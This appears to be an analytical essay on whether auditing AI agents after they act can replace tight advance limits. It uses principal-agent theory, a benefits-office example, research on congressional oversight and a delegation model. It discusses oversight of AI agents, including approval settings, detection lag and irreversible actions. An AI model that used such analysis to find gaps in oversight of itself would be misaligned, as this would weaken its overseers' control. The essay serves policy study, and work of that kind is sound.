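# Whether accountability after the fact can replace narrow discretion for AI agents

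## What does it mean to hold an agent to account afterwards instead of limiting it beforehand?

Ex post accountability means controlling an agent by reviewing its conduct after it has acted. The reviewer has some authority to reverse the act, sanction someone for it, or change what the agent may do next time. An ex ante limit restricts the agent before it acts, for example through a rule, a permission, a spending cap or a required approval. Nearly every organisation uses some of each. Legislatures, for instance, often give officials a loose mandate and rely on courts, auditors and committee hearings to deal with abuses. People who hand tasks to AI systems must now also decide how much to rely on each kind of control.

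This section uses terms from principal-agent theory, which began in economics and spread to law and political science. The principal is the person or body that delegates a task and bears the result. The agent carries out the task and may be an official, an employee or an AI system. Discretion is the range of actions the agent may choose from without asking. Drift is the gap between what the agent does and what the principal would have wanted. Administrative lawyers call drift "agency slack". *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, an Open Casebook teaching text on US administrative law, explains that a principal who confirms every detail gets little out of delegating, while one who checks too little lets the agent pursue its own goals.

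### The benefits office

Suppose the principal is an office that pays housing benefit, and its agent is a caseworker who decides which claimants qualify and how much they get. One claimant, a warehouse worker, is paid every four weeks, so once a year two paydays fall in the same calendar month and his income appears to double.

The office could write a detailed rulebook under which benefit stops in any month when income passes a ceiling, the caseworker cannot waive the ceiling, and any payment above £500 needs a supervisor's signature. These ex ante limits leave her almost no discretion. She can't favour a friend, and two claimants with the same figures get the same answer. But she also has to stop the warehouse worker's benefit, though anyone can see from his payslips that he is no richer than before.

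Or the office could tell her to help people who cannot afford their rent, let her decide who they are, and have an auditor read a sample of her files each quarter. Now she pays the warehouse worker. But she may also refuse a man because he was rude to her, and the office will not know unless the auditor later reads his file. The office has exchanged mistakes in cases the rulebook's writers did not foresee for mistakes caused by the caseworker's judgement or motives, which it learns about late.

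*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely supplying information because sanctions are possible, even if nobody imposes them. He counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, as well as the forum's power to block or amend a decision. An audit alone is therefore not accountability, and if nobody reads the auditor's reports, nobody is holding the caseworker to account. The forum can also be someone other than the principal, such as a court where a claimant challenges the caseworker's refusal.

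Some supervision falls between the two types. A supervisor who watches the caseworker send a batch of refusal letters and stops her halfway can hold back the remaining letters, but not the ones already posted.

### What review is for

Review does five jobs for the office, and they need different things in order to work.

Deterrence means that an agent behaves better now because she expects a sanction later. A caseworker who knows that the auditor may open any file will hesitate to refuse the rude man, so the audit improves decisions even in files that no auditor reads. This is a large part of why review takes little work. But of the five jobs, only deterrence needs an agent who cares about consequences for herself. A caseworker who will retire in a week on a safe pension has much less reason to worry about the next audit.

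Selection means keeping good agents and removing bad ones on the evidence of past conduct. If audits show that one caseworker refuses twice as many valid claims as her colleagues, the office can move her to other work, which helps claimants even if she never feared being moved. This requires that past files be a fair guide to future ones and that the office have someone to replace her.

With correction, the agent's attitude matters even less, because the office itself finds the wrong refusal and pays the money it owes. But correction works only if someone can still undo the harm, and that depends on timing. Suppose the caseworker wrongly stops a tenant's benefit in March and the auditor finds the mistake in June. Those three months are the detection lag, the time between a harmful act and its discovery by someone who can respond. Back pay will cover the arrears, but if the landlord evicted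 the tenant in May, it will not return the flat. Reversibility is the share of the harm that the office can still undo when it finds out, and in this case the eviction reduced it before the auditor found the mistake.

The office also learns where its own instructions are at fault. If the auditor finds that forty people lost a month's benefit because two paydays fell in the same month, the fault lies with the income ceiling, and the office can rewrite it. The office can learn as much from an irreversible mistake as from a reversible one, but the harm is greater. Bovens treated learning as one of three perspectives for assessing accountability, along with a democratic perspective, which concerns popular control, and a constitutional one, which concerns the abuse of power.

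Finally, review lets the people affected get reasons for a decision and dispute them with someone who can change the result. The tenant wants both, and they are worth something to him even when the original decision was right.

### An AI agent in the caseworker's place

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. An agent doing the caseworker's job would read the claim, look up the wages, work out the entitlement, write to the claimant and release the money. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports that governments are exploring AI for benefits eligibility. Much of the attraction is the volume of work it could handle. The paper cites an estimate of about one billion small transactions a year in British government services, many of them standard and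 rule-based.

The office can again either confine the AI agent with permissions and fixed rules or give it a broad instruction and audit the files. Some discretion will remain in most cases because instructions are rarely complete, as Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Software work gives a rough idea of how much. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in coding sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. With the same split, a benefits office would make most of the decisions about who deserves help and leave the AI agent to make most of those about which payslips count.

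Review can still do four of its five jobs when the agent is an AI, at least in principle. The office can still repay a tenant, replace one model with another, rewrite its instructions and give claimants a human being to appeal to. The fifth job, deterrence, is doubtful because the standard theory assumes a self-interested agent who will shirk if the incentives are poor. Wuttke and colleagues point out that an AI system instead drifts for technical reasons, such as biased training data or a badly defined objective. If an AI agent misreads four-weekly pay because of a gap in its training, the prospect of an audit would not fill that gap.

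Some of the jobs that accountability can still do also become harder. Wuttke and colleagues describe a problem of dependency: once a government has run down its own staff and expertise, it can no longer easily take a task back. That weakens selection, because the benefits office can't credibly threaten to dismiss a bad agent when nobody else can do the work. They also describe AI systems that give people no clear way to challenge a decision. In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, they showed people short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services, some led by humans and some using AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that the AI's decisions were hard to understand, reverse or contest. The experiment measured reactions to written descriptions,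 so it can't show whether real appeals against AI decisions work, but it does suggest that people value the chance to get an answer separately from the quality of the service.

Scale also matters, because an AI agent can make far more mistakes than a human between audits. To take invented figures, a human caseworker who decides 40 claims a week and gets one in fifty wrong will make about ten mistakes between quarterly audits. An AI agent with the same error rate that decides 4,000 claims a working day will make about 5,200. The higher volume also helps the auditor find mistakes sooner. A random sample of 100 files from the agent's first morning would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one mistake, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. The office could therefore keep the damage small by auditing daily. If it keeps the quarterly timetable, it will have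 less control over the agent than it had over the caseworker, even though nobody decided to loosen that control.

### What AI agents do unsupervised in late 2026

Consumers can already buy an agent of this sort. OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that they schedule meetings, arrange travel, help with budgets and write code. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using one to delegating work to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", jobs that involve a good deal of discretion.

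On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. It can also start tasks that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot uses discretion when it notices the price cut and checks the policy, but the need for approval limits it beforehand.

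OpenAI has kept several such limits. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), although Dots can now also sign in to websites for the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes graded permissions for apps that users connect to ChatGPT, with labels such as "Allow read" and "Allow low-risk". The standard account-wide setting has no option to allow everything, though individual apps may have one. Actions that are difficult to undo, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a purchase, may need an additional review. This review is an ex ante limit because an action must pass it before going ahead.

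People tend to relax limits like these with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks for approval before each action. Newer users let it run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, like the supervisor who stops the letters halfway. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. These figures predate Dots by more than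 half a year and come mostly from programmers, who can often restore an earlier version of a file, so they are a weak guide to how closely people will watch an agent that handles their email.

### The argument under test

The case against relying on review after machines have acted is much older than AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped the machines six months earlier. He could have switched them off at any time, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener concluded that people who use such a machine had better be quite sure beforehand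 that its purpose is the one they really want.

Applied to AI agents and put in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Review can replace an ex ante limit only if someone can undo the harm, someone able to respond notices it in time, and the agent that caused it is one that sanctions move.
2. AI agents make harm harder to undo.
3. AI agents make harm harder to notice in time.
4. Sanctions move an AI agent less than they move a person, or not at all.
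5. Therefore review cannot replace narrow discretion for AI agents.

Wiener's warning supports steps 2 and 3. It has no bearing on step 4, which is about motives and not speed.

The argument depends mostly on step 1, which is less obvious than it looks because it requires all three conditions at once. An office that finds every wrong refusal within a day and repays it the next has little need to threaten its caseworkers with sanctions. Conversely, surgeons have wide discretion over cuts that nobody can undo, partly because they have a licence and a reputation to lose. Perhaps, then, strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. An AI agent that was weak on all three would still need narrow discretion, but one that was weak only on sanctions might not.

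Steps 2 and 3 are factual claims, and whether they hold will vary with the task. There is already some evidence against step 2. In a sample of nearly a million actions by AI agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and one example is emailing a customer, which Dots can do. Step 4 concerns only the AI agent, but sanctions can reach the manager who chose the benefits office's agent and the company that sold it.

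The conclusion in step 5, that review cannot do the job, also doesn't follow from the premises in steps 2 to 4, that AI agents weaken the conditions for review. It follows only if the weakening is large enough to matter for the decision in question. The weakening could well be large enough when an AI agent stops a tenant's benefit and still be trivial when the same agent reminds him to upload his payslip.

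## Why was review thought able to replace tight limits on officials?

The idea that later review can replace tight limits owes much to American political scientists of the 1980s, who wanted to explain why Congress gives agencies so much power and then seems to pay them so little attention. Until the late 1970s, most scholars believed that Congress really was inattentive. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) recount in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* that these scholars observed that Congress rarely cut an agency's budget, revised its mandate or rejected a president's nominee. They concluded that courts and interest groups had more influence over agencies than Congress did.

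Weingast and Moran then pointed out that if agencies fear Congress enough, they never defy it, and Congress never has to punish them. The number of punishments will therefore be close to zero whether Congress has perfect control or none at all. This answered the charge that Congress neglected oversight, but it made the new theory hard to test, because inaction by Congress no longer counted as evidence for either side.

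### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz described how legislators who know less than their agencies could still keep them in line. They distinguished "police patrol" oversight from "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the examples of reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. This takes time that legislators could spend on something else. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agency, and waits for them to complain. The groups usually know the subject well and are keen to tell their representatives when an agency acts against their interests.

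In the benefits office, the quarterly audit is a police patrol. The office could add a fire alarm by telling every tenant how to appeal and giving a local advice centre a direct line to the manager. An adviser who sees the same wrong refusal forty times will call the manager. The caseworker knows this, so she has a reason to avoid wrong refusals, and if the alarm works perfectly, no one ever needs to use it. Tenants and advisers do most of the work of watching her.

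This made wide discretion seem low-risk, but only for harm that somebody notices and resents. If the caseworker underpays a tenant by £30 a week, the tenant may well complain, but a tenant she overpays by £30 probably won't. An auditor reading a random sample of files could catch both kinds of mistake.

### Why procedures came in

Three years later, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast were less confident about monitoring and punishment in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (1987). They asked how, or even whether, politicians can make sure that officials carry out their policies, given limited resources for watching agencies. They compared oversight (monitoring, rewarding and punishing) with another kind of control, the procedures that an agency must follow.

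Monitoring costs are only part of the difficulty, because a legislature can find a bad decision at once and still be unable to reverse it. Epstein and O'Halloran show this with a diagram. In a simpler version with invented numbers, policy can take any value from 0 to 100. The House of Representatives would most like 30, the Senate 40 and the President 60, and they pass a law that they expect to produce 40. The agency that administers the law would most like 70.

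The agency sets policy at 60. Both chambers want to go back to 40, but a new law needs the President's agreement, and 60 is exactly what he wants. (The example leaves out Congress's power to override him with a large enough majority.) If the agency had gone to 65, both chambers and the President would have gained by moving policy back to 60. The threat of reversal therefore restrains the agency a little, but policy still drifts by 20 points even though everyone can see it happening.

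Now suppose that Congress had required by law that policy stay between 35 and 45. The agency would choose 45, and a court could strike down anything higher without waiting for the two chambers and the President to agree. Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that Congress may want to limit the agency more tightly than it could through its power to overturn decisions.

Procedures are a looser way to limit officials in advance. Congress decides whom an agency must consult, what evidence it must weigh and what it must publish, but leaves the result to the agency. The benefits office could require the caseworker to telephone a claimant before refusing him. She could still refuse, but she would have heard about the four-weekly paydays. Procedures also help the fire alarm work, since an interest group that gets notice of a proposed regulation can complain before the agency adopts it.

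These procedures also have drawbacks. Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, argued that procedures designed to make an agency technically competent often leave it room to drift from what politicians want, while those that keep it politically obedient produce little new information about what a policy will do. Procedures also do not always favour the people Congress meant to help. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied how a federal agency handled public comments when it changed the way Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries.

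Hall and Miler (2008) add that procedures and detailed statutes reduce the need for legislators to step in later but do not remove it. Sometimes the procedures work only because a legislator responds to a complaint. On this view, review only partly replaces limits. A legislature gives up detailed instructions about results and relies instead on procedures, complaints and occasional intervention.

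### Did legislatures make the exchange?

If legislators thought review could replace tight limits, we would expect them to write looser statutes when they can count on other ways of controlling an agency, and more detailed ones when they cannot. Hall and Miler credit Bawn's 1997 work and that of Huber and Shipan with drawing attention to how legislators selectively add detail to a statute when they doubt that the agency will be faithful later.

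Huber and Shipan's book *Deliberate Discretion?* contains the best-known test. According to an anonymous student's summary, Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, they measured discretion by counting the words in statutes, reasoning that a longer statute usually contains more instructions and so leaves officials less to decide. Most of the words concerned what officials should do rather than the procedure for doing it. The theory predicts that politicians will delegate less when they disagree more with the officials, or when the legislature is better able to write detailed laws. They will delegate more when the subject is technically complex, or when they can replace detailed limits with other means of getting the policy they want.

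To test the theory, Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, collected every bill affecting recipients of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, that American states enacted over two years. The states were legislating on much the same subject but differed in party control, legislative capacity and the other controls available. The next chapter of the book, *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, reports that political and institutional context had a significant effect on how majorities designed their statutes. This supports the general view that legislators adjust discretion to circumstances. It is weaker support for the idea that they exchange tight limits for later review, which concerns only one of the four factors examined, the availability of other controls. The other three were conflict between legislature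 and agency, conflict between the two chambers, and legislative capacity.

The word count also measures what a legislature tried to do, not what officials then did. The student who wrote the Wikisum summary wondered whether more detailed laws really produce better results. Boushey and McGrath (2016) come closer to measuring agency behaviour. They found that agency rulemaking in American states increased most sharply where the legislature could not veto regulations. That fits the idea that a later veto restrains officials, though agencies that write more rules don't necessarily write worse ones.

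Epstein and O'Halloran measured discretion in federal law, using 257 important acts from 1947 to 1992. For each act they took the share of major provisions that delegated authority to the executive, *r*. They then checked which of 14 kinds of constraint the act contained, such as spending limits, reporting duties or a right of appeal. If an act contained *k* of the 14, its discretion score was

*d* = *r* − *r* × *k*/14.

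For example, an act with 40 provisions, 20 of which delegate authority, and 7 kinds of constraint has a delegation ratio of 0.5. The constraints remove half of that, so the act scores 0.25. The average score across all the acts was 0.18. Twenty-five acts delegated nothing, including the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, which had 71 major provisions. Only nine scored above 0.5, including laws on health research and military conscription.

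Congress gave away less discretion than its critics feared, and even less to presidents it distrusted. Under divided government, when the president's party did not control both chambers, discretion was about four points lower, or roughly a fifth of the average. Over the period, the rate of delegation stayed fairly constant while the constraints grew. Epstein and O'Halloran suggest that a fixed number of legislators found it harder to watch a growing government, so they enlisted courts, interest groups and other officials to help.

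These figures don't settle whether review replaced limits, because both lower the score, *d*. A spending cap, which restricts an agency before it acts, lowers it by the same amount as an appeal, which corrects the agency afterwards. The separate frequencies are slightly more informative. Half of the acts capped spending and 79% added requirements about how to make rules. Only 26% created an appeals procedure, 13% gave Congress a veto over regulations, and 7% named an outside body to review the agency's activities. Congress can hold a hearing without writing one into a statute, so the low figures for review are an undercount, but the acts don't show legislators abandoning limits.

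Committees that held more oversight hearings also tended to report laws that gave agencies more discretion. This could be evidence that Congress accepted review in place of tight limits: committees may have given agencies more freedom because they planned to watch them. But Epstein and O'Halloran use the number of hearings to measure how complex a subject is, and they expect Congress to leave complex subjects to experts. The regressions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

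Their discussion of airline safety is more useful for deciding when wide discretion makes sense. Congress has good reason to delegate because legislators and the president want much the same thing, fewer accidents at bearable cost, and failures are easy to detect. Nobody can undo a plane crash, but shared goals and quick detection seem to make up for that. This counts against a rule that review works only when all its conditions are fully met.

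Feinstein (2017), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, tested whether review changes what agencies do. He assembled 14,431 "infractions", or criticisms of agencies in inspectors' reports, lists from the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit body) and newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year and whether the criticism came back the year after. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. In an average year there were 656 infractions, of which 239 continued or returned, and Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from doing so.

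In one of his examples, Congress ordered the federal road safety agency in 2000 to build a system for analysing accident claims by mid-2002, after failed Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people. The agency was slow to do so, and a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing in 2002. The first part of the system was ready nine months later.

Feinstein's estimate is good evidence that review can work on officials, though committees choose which infractions to take up and may favour those an agency is readiest to fix. His measure also depends on inspectors and journalists repeating a criticism, which they may stop doing even if the agency hasn't fixed the problem. He attributes the effect of committee hearings to the threat of legislation. Only Congress as a whole can pass that legislation, so a committee that fears what its colleagues might enact will sometimes leave a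 bad decision alone.

Scholars also disagree about how much review there is. MacDonald (2023) found that one congressional committee had substantially reduced its oversight of agencies since the late 1980s and spent more of its hearings on policy. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, counted a wider range of actions and concluded that Congress oversees the executive far more often than scholars had thought. Feinstein also found that both chambers held more critical hearings than a generation earlier. MacDonald's result may apply only to the committee he studied, but it shows that review can decline after a legislature has relied on it to grant discretion, while the discretion remains in law.

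### How review can make decisions worse

Other work shows that strong review can also do harm, because an agent who expects it changes her behaviour in ways the reviewer didn't intend.

Patty and Turner (2021), in *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking*, model an expert who recommends a policy and an overseer, with different goals, who accepts or rejects it. They find that the prospect of rejection can lead the expert to make choices so bad that the overseer might do better to give up review entirely. An invented case from the benefits office shows one way this can happen.

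A caseworker can request small or large emergency grants for tenants who are behind on their rent, and a manager approves or rejects each request. The caseworker knows each tenant's circumstances, but the manager sees only the size of the grant. The table shows how much the manager values each grant, compared with paying nothing.

| Tenant's situation | Tenants | Small grant | Large grant |
|---|---|---|---|
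| Owes a little | 50 | +3 | not needed |
| Owes a lot, and the landlord will let him stay if he pays | 25 | −1 | +4 |
| Owes a lot, and the landlord will evict him anyway | 25 | −1 | −5 |

The caseworker is softer-hearted than the manager and wants to help everyone who owes a lot, including those whom the landlord will evict anyway.

1. Without review, she gives 50 small grants and 50 large ones. The total value to the manager is 50 × 3 + 25 × 4 − 25 × 5 = 125.
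2. With a veto, the manager looks at the large requests. She cannot tell the hopeful cases from the hopeless ones, and on average a large grant loses half a point. She rejects them all.
3. The caseworker sees this coming. She would sooner give a tenant something than nothing, so she asks for a small grant for everybody.
4. The manager approves, because a small grant is still worth one point on average. But the total is now 50 × 3 − 50 × 1 = 100.

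The manager acted sensibly at each step, but having a veto lost her 25 points. In 25 of the cases, she and the caseworker would both have preferred a large grant. A written ban on large grants would also have produced 100 points, so the veto had the same effect as a rigid limit, though nobody decided to impose one. If the manager had known the landlords' intentions, she could have approved only the useful large grants and reached 250.

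Political scientists call this review "ex post" because the overseer moves after the expert. But if the policy takes effect only once the overseer accepts it, the review is a required approval under the definitions used here, and so an ex ante limit. The argument can also apply to reversal after the fact, because it requires only that the expert expects somebody less informed to overrule her and adjusts her choice beforehand.

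Reviewers can also distort how agents spend their time. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) model an agency that decides whether to issue a regulation and how much work to put into it. Some of the work is visible to the overseer, such as a thick record of evidence and replies to objections, and some is hidden, such as the care behind the scientific analysis. The quality of the regulation, *f*(*a*O, *a*U), rises with both visible work *a*O and hidden work *a*U, but each extra hour on either adds less than the one before. The overseer sees only *a*O and can only uphold the regulation or strike it down.

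A judge will uphold a regulation if she infers that it is better than the status quo. Her only evidence is the agency's visible work, so the agency does more of that than it otherwise would and too little of the work she can't see. The regulation improves overall, but it would improve more if the agency spent some of the time it puts into the record on the science instead.

Whether this kind of oversight helps depends on what is wrong with the agency. If the agency shares society's goals but is lazy, a demanding overseer helps, provided she doesn't demand so much that it gives up regulating. If the agency works hard towards the wrong goals, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that this oversight never does better than the better of two simpler options, leaving the agency alone or forbidding the regulation. This weakens the case for using review to stop agencies from pursuing the wrong goals,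 but the result applies to a reviewer who has only a veto and sees only part of the work. A court that can order compensation, or a manager who can retrain her staff, has more options.

The effect of review also depends on what the reviewer judges. *Reviewing Procedure vs. Judging Substance* (Turner 2021) models an agency that chooses a policy and how much effort to put into carrying it out. Under procedural review, the overseer judges only the effort, so the agency can make full use of what it knows about the policy. Under substantive review, she judges the policy as well. If the agency expects her to misread a sound but surprising choice, it may try to avoid reversal by ignoring its own information and hiding what it is doing.

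In the benefits office, procedural review would check that the caseworker had telephoned the claimant and read his payslips. Substantive review would also check whether she had set the right amount. An auditor who doesn't understand four-weekly pay might mark a correct payment as an error, and after that happened once, the caseworker might start refusing claims from people paid that way. According to Turner, substantive review can help or hurt the overseer depending on the setting, and in some settings the overseer does better if she cannot see the substance at all.

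Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, trace a related set of problems to the principal judging the agent as well as the decision. Selection and deterrence sometimes conflict, because an agent who wants to look like a good agent makes a worse decision. In their example, a US Secretary of Transportation, with the President as principal, must decide whether to require rear-view cameras in new cars. The cameras are equally likely to be a good idea or a waste of money, and the Secretary knows more than the President about which is true.

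Suppose that 80% of possible secretaries are faithful and require cameras only when they are worthwhile, which is half the time, while 20% favour the car industry and never require them. If the Secretary decides against cameras, the probability that he favours the industry rises from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. A replacement would have only a 20% chance of favouring it, so the President has good reason to dismiss him. A faithful secretary who wants to keep his job will therefore require cameras even when he knows they are a waste. Both are acting rationally, and watching the Secretary more closely won't help unless the President also learns whether cameras are worthwhile.

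Gersen and Stephenson call this pandering, and describe four other distortions with the same root:

- Posturing is taking a bold risk when the safe choice is probably better.
- Persistence is sticking to an earlier policy after the evidence has turned against it.
- Populism is harming an unpopular group more than even the principal would want.
- Political correctness is favouring a sympathetic group more than the principal would want.

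Their remedies include giving some decisions to less accountable bodies, such as courts, and adding a second overseer. But they warn that "oversight is no panacea" and can make the distortions worse.

### What the theory assumes about the agent

All of this work assumes an agent who cares about outcomes. Epstein and O'Halloran mention officials who want bigger budgets, a professional reputation or a well-paid job after government. The overseer needs some idea of which way the agent leans, though she does not need to know everything about the agent. The manager rejected large grants because she knew that the caseworker was soft-hearted. If an AI agent's mistakes come from a gap in its training, they may lean one way for tenants with four-weekly pay and the other way for tenants with two jobs. She would then learn less from its past requests about how far to trust the next one.

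For review to deter an agent, the agent must also foresee it. An agent that doesn't foresee review won't be deterred, but it won't pander to the reviewer either. Suppose an AI agent replaces the caseworker and requests the same grants as she would, but never anticipates the manager's veto. It will keep requesting 50 large grants, the manager will reject them all, and the 50 useful small grants that remain will be worth 150 to the manager. That is more than the 125 the manager would get without review, and more than the 100 she gets when a shrewd human caseworker works around her veto. A reviewer may therefore gain more from a veto over a naive agent than over a strategic one, even though the veto will never deter the naive agent.

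The agent also needs something to lose, such as a post, a budget or the freedom to act without new legislation. The Secretary requires useless cameras because he wants to stay in office, and the same wish might keep him honest if the President were better informed. It is far from clear what would give an AI agent a similar incentive.

Finally, the models have the agent make one choice and the overseer respond to it. Real legislatures roughly fit this pattern because agencies act slowly. The road safety agency already had more than a year to work on its system when the subcommittee complained, and the complaint still came in time to be useful. The agencies in Feinstein's study committed 656 infractions a year, while the two chambers of Congress held roughly 300 critical hearings a year. An AI agent that decides 4,000 claims a day and gets one in fifty wrong would make 656 mistakes in a little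 over eight working days.

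## Under what conditions does review replace a limit?

Review can replace a limit when it prevents at least as much harm as the limit would have. Economists have a standard model for working out what a limit prevents. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, credit Holmström with the first formal analysis, in work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied the same kind of problem when the principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently. The cap in the following model comes from that work, but the review is an original addition for illustration, and its figures are invented.

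### A cap on its own

Suppose the benefits office lets an agent decide the size of emergency grants. The right grant is ω, measured as a fraction of £1,000, so ω = 0.3 means £300. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent can see ω and the office can't.

The agent prefers to pay ω + *b*, where ω is the amount the tenant should get and *b* is the agent's drift, both in thousands of pounds. With *b* = 0.2, a tenant who should get £300 gets £500. The office's loss is the square of the gap between the grant and ω, so a £200 error gives a loss of 0.2² = 0.04, and a £400 error gives four times that loss.

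A caseworker's *b* might come from compassion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that AI agents usually have no hidden agenda at present, but an agent's *b* might still come from training on records from a city with higher rents. In that case, "prefers" just means what the agent would do if nothing stopped it.

If the office sets no cap, the agent overpays by *b* every time and the average loss is *b*². If the office sets a cap *c*, the agent pays ω + *b* where the cap allows and *c* where it doesn't. The cap therefore affects every case in which ω is above *c* − *b*, and the average loss is

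*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + ∫ (*c* − ω)² dω, with the integral running from *c* − *b* to 1,

which works out as

*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

The slope of this function is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*. That is the best cap, and it gives a loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

With *b* = 0.2, the best cap is £800, which cuts the loss from 0.040 to 0.029. The agent still pays £200 too much to each of the 60% of tenants who should get less than £600. It overpays tenants who should get between £600 and £800 by less than before, and underpays those who should get more than £800 by up to £200. No other cap does better, because the right grants for the tenants this cap affects average exactly £800.

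Half of the gain comes from ruling out grants above £1,000, which are never right. A cap of exactly £1,000 would leave no tenant short and would alone reduce the loss to 0.035.

These results hold for *b* up to 1/2. When *b* is larger, the office does best to pay everyone £500 and ignore what the agent knows. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, credit Melumad and Shibano with showing that this is the best fixed rule, and prove that rules involving chance cannot improve on it.

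### Adding a sanction

Now suppose an auditor reviews grants after the agent has paid them and finds an overpayment with probability *p*. If the auditor finds one, the agent receives a sanction of size *S*.

The agent also measures its losses in squared distances, so paying the right amount instead of its preferred amount costs it *b*². Overpaying costs it *pS* on average. It will therefore stay honest when

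*pS* ≥ *b*².

If the sanction is the same for any overpayment, the agent has no reason to overpay only a little, so a sanction too small to stop it from overpaying altogether has no effect. If the sanction grew with the size of the overpayment, the agent would overpay gradually less as sanctions became harsher.

With *b* = 0.2, *S* must be at least 0.4 if the chance of detection is one in ten, and at least 4 if it is one in a hundred. The agent would find a loss of 4 as bad as a grant £2,000 away from the one it wanted, and no grant in this scheme could be that far off. So the office would have to threaten something outside the case, such as the agent's job.

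When the sanction is large enough, the loss falls to zero, so the office needs no cap and has no money to recover. The surgeon with a licence to lose is in this position. In the model, step 1 of the argument under test is therefore too strict in requiring all three conditions, because detection with an effective sanction is enough even if the harm is permanent.

### When only correction is left

If the agent does not respond to sanctions, *S* drops out, and review helps only by repairing harm. Let *r* be the share of the harm that the office undoes when the auditor finds an overpayment. Review then removes a share *pr* of the loss and leaves a loss of (1 − *pr*)*b*².

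The best cap removes a share 4*b*/3 of the same loss. Review alone therefore does at least as well as the cap alone when

*pr* ≥ 4*b*/3.

For *b* = 0.2 the threshold is 0.27, which isn't very demanding. An auditor who finds half of the overpayments, in an office that then undoes 60% of the harm from them, reaches 0.30. The threshold falls to 0.07 for *b* = 0.05, because a cap does little to restrain an agent that barely drifts, and rises to 0.53 for *b* = 0.4.

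Since *p* and *r* multiply, an office can't choose them separately. If a hurried audit after one week finds half of the overpayments while 80% of the harm is still reversible, it removes 40% of the loss. A careful audit at the end of the quarter might find 90% of the overpayments, but if only a quarter of the harm is reversible by then, it removes 22.5% of the loss, which is less than the cap removes.

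The office can of course use a cap and an audit together. Assume that the audit corrects overpayments but not the shortfalls that the cap itself creates. An auditor who checks files against the rules will find nothing wrong with £800 paid to someone who needed £950. The loss becomes

(1 − *pr*)[*b*²(*c* − *b*) + *b*³/3] + (1 − *c*)³/3,

and the best cap is

*c* = 1 − *b*√(1 − *pr*).

The table gives the results for *b* = 0.2.

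| Share of the harm that review undoes (*pr*) | Best cap | Loss with review alone | Loss with review and the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £800 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | £827 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 0.50 | £859 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | £900 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 1 | £1,000 | 0 | 0 |

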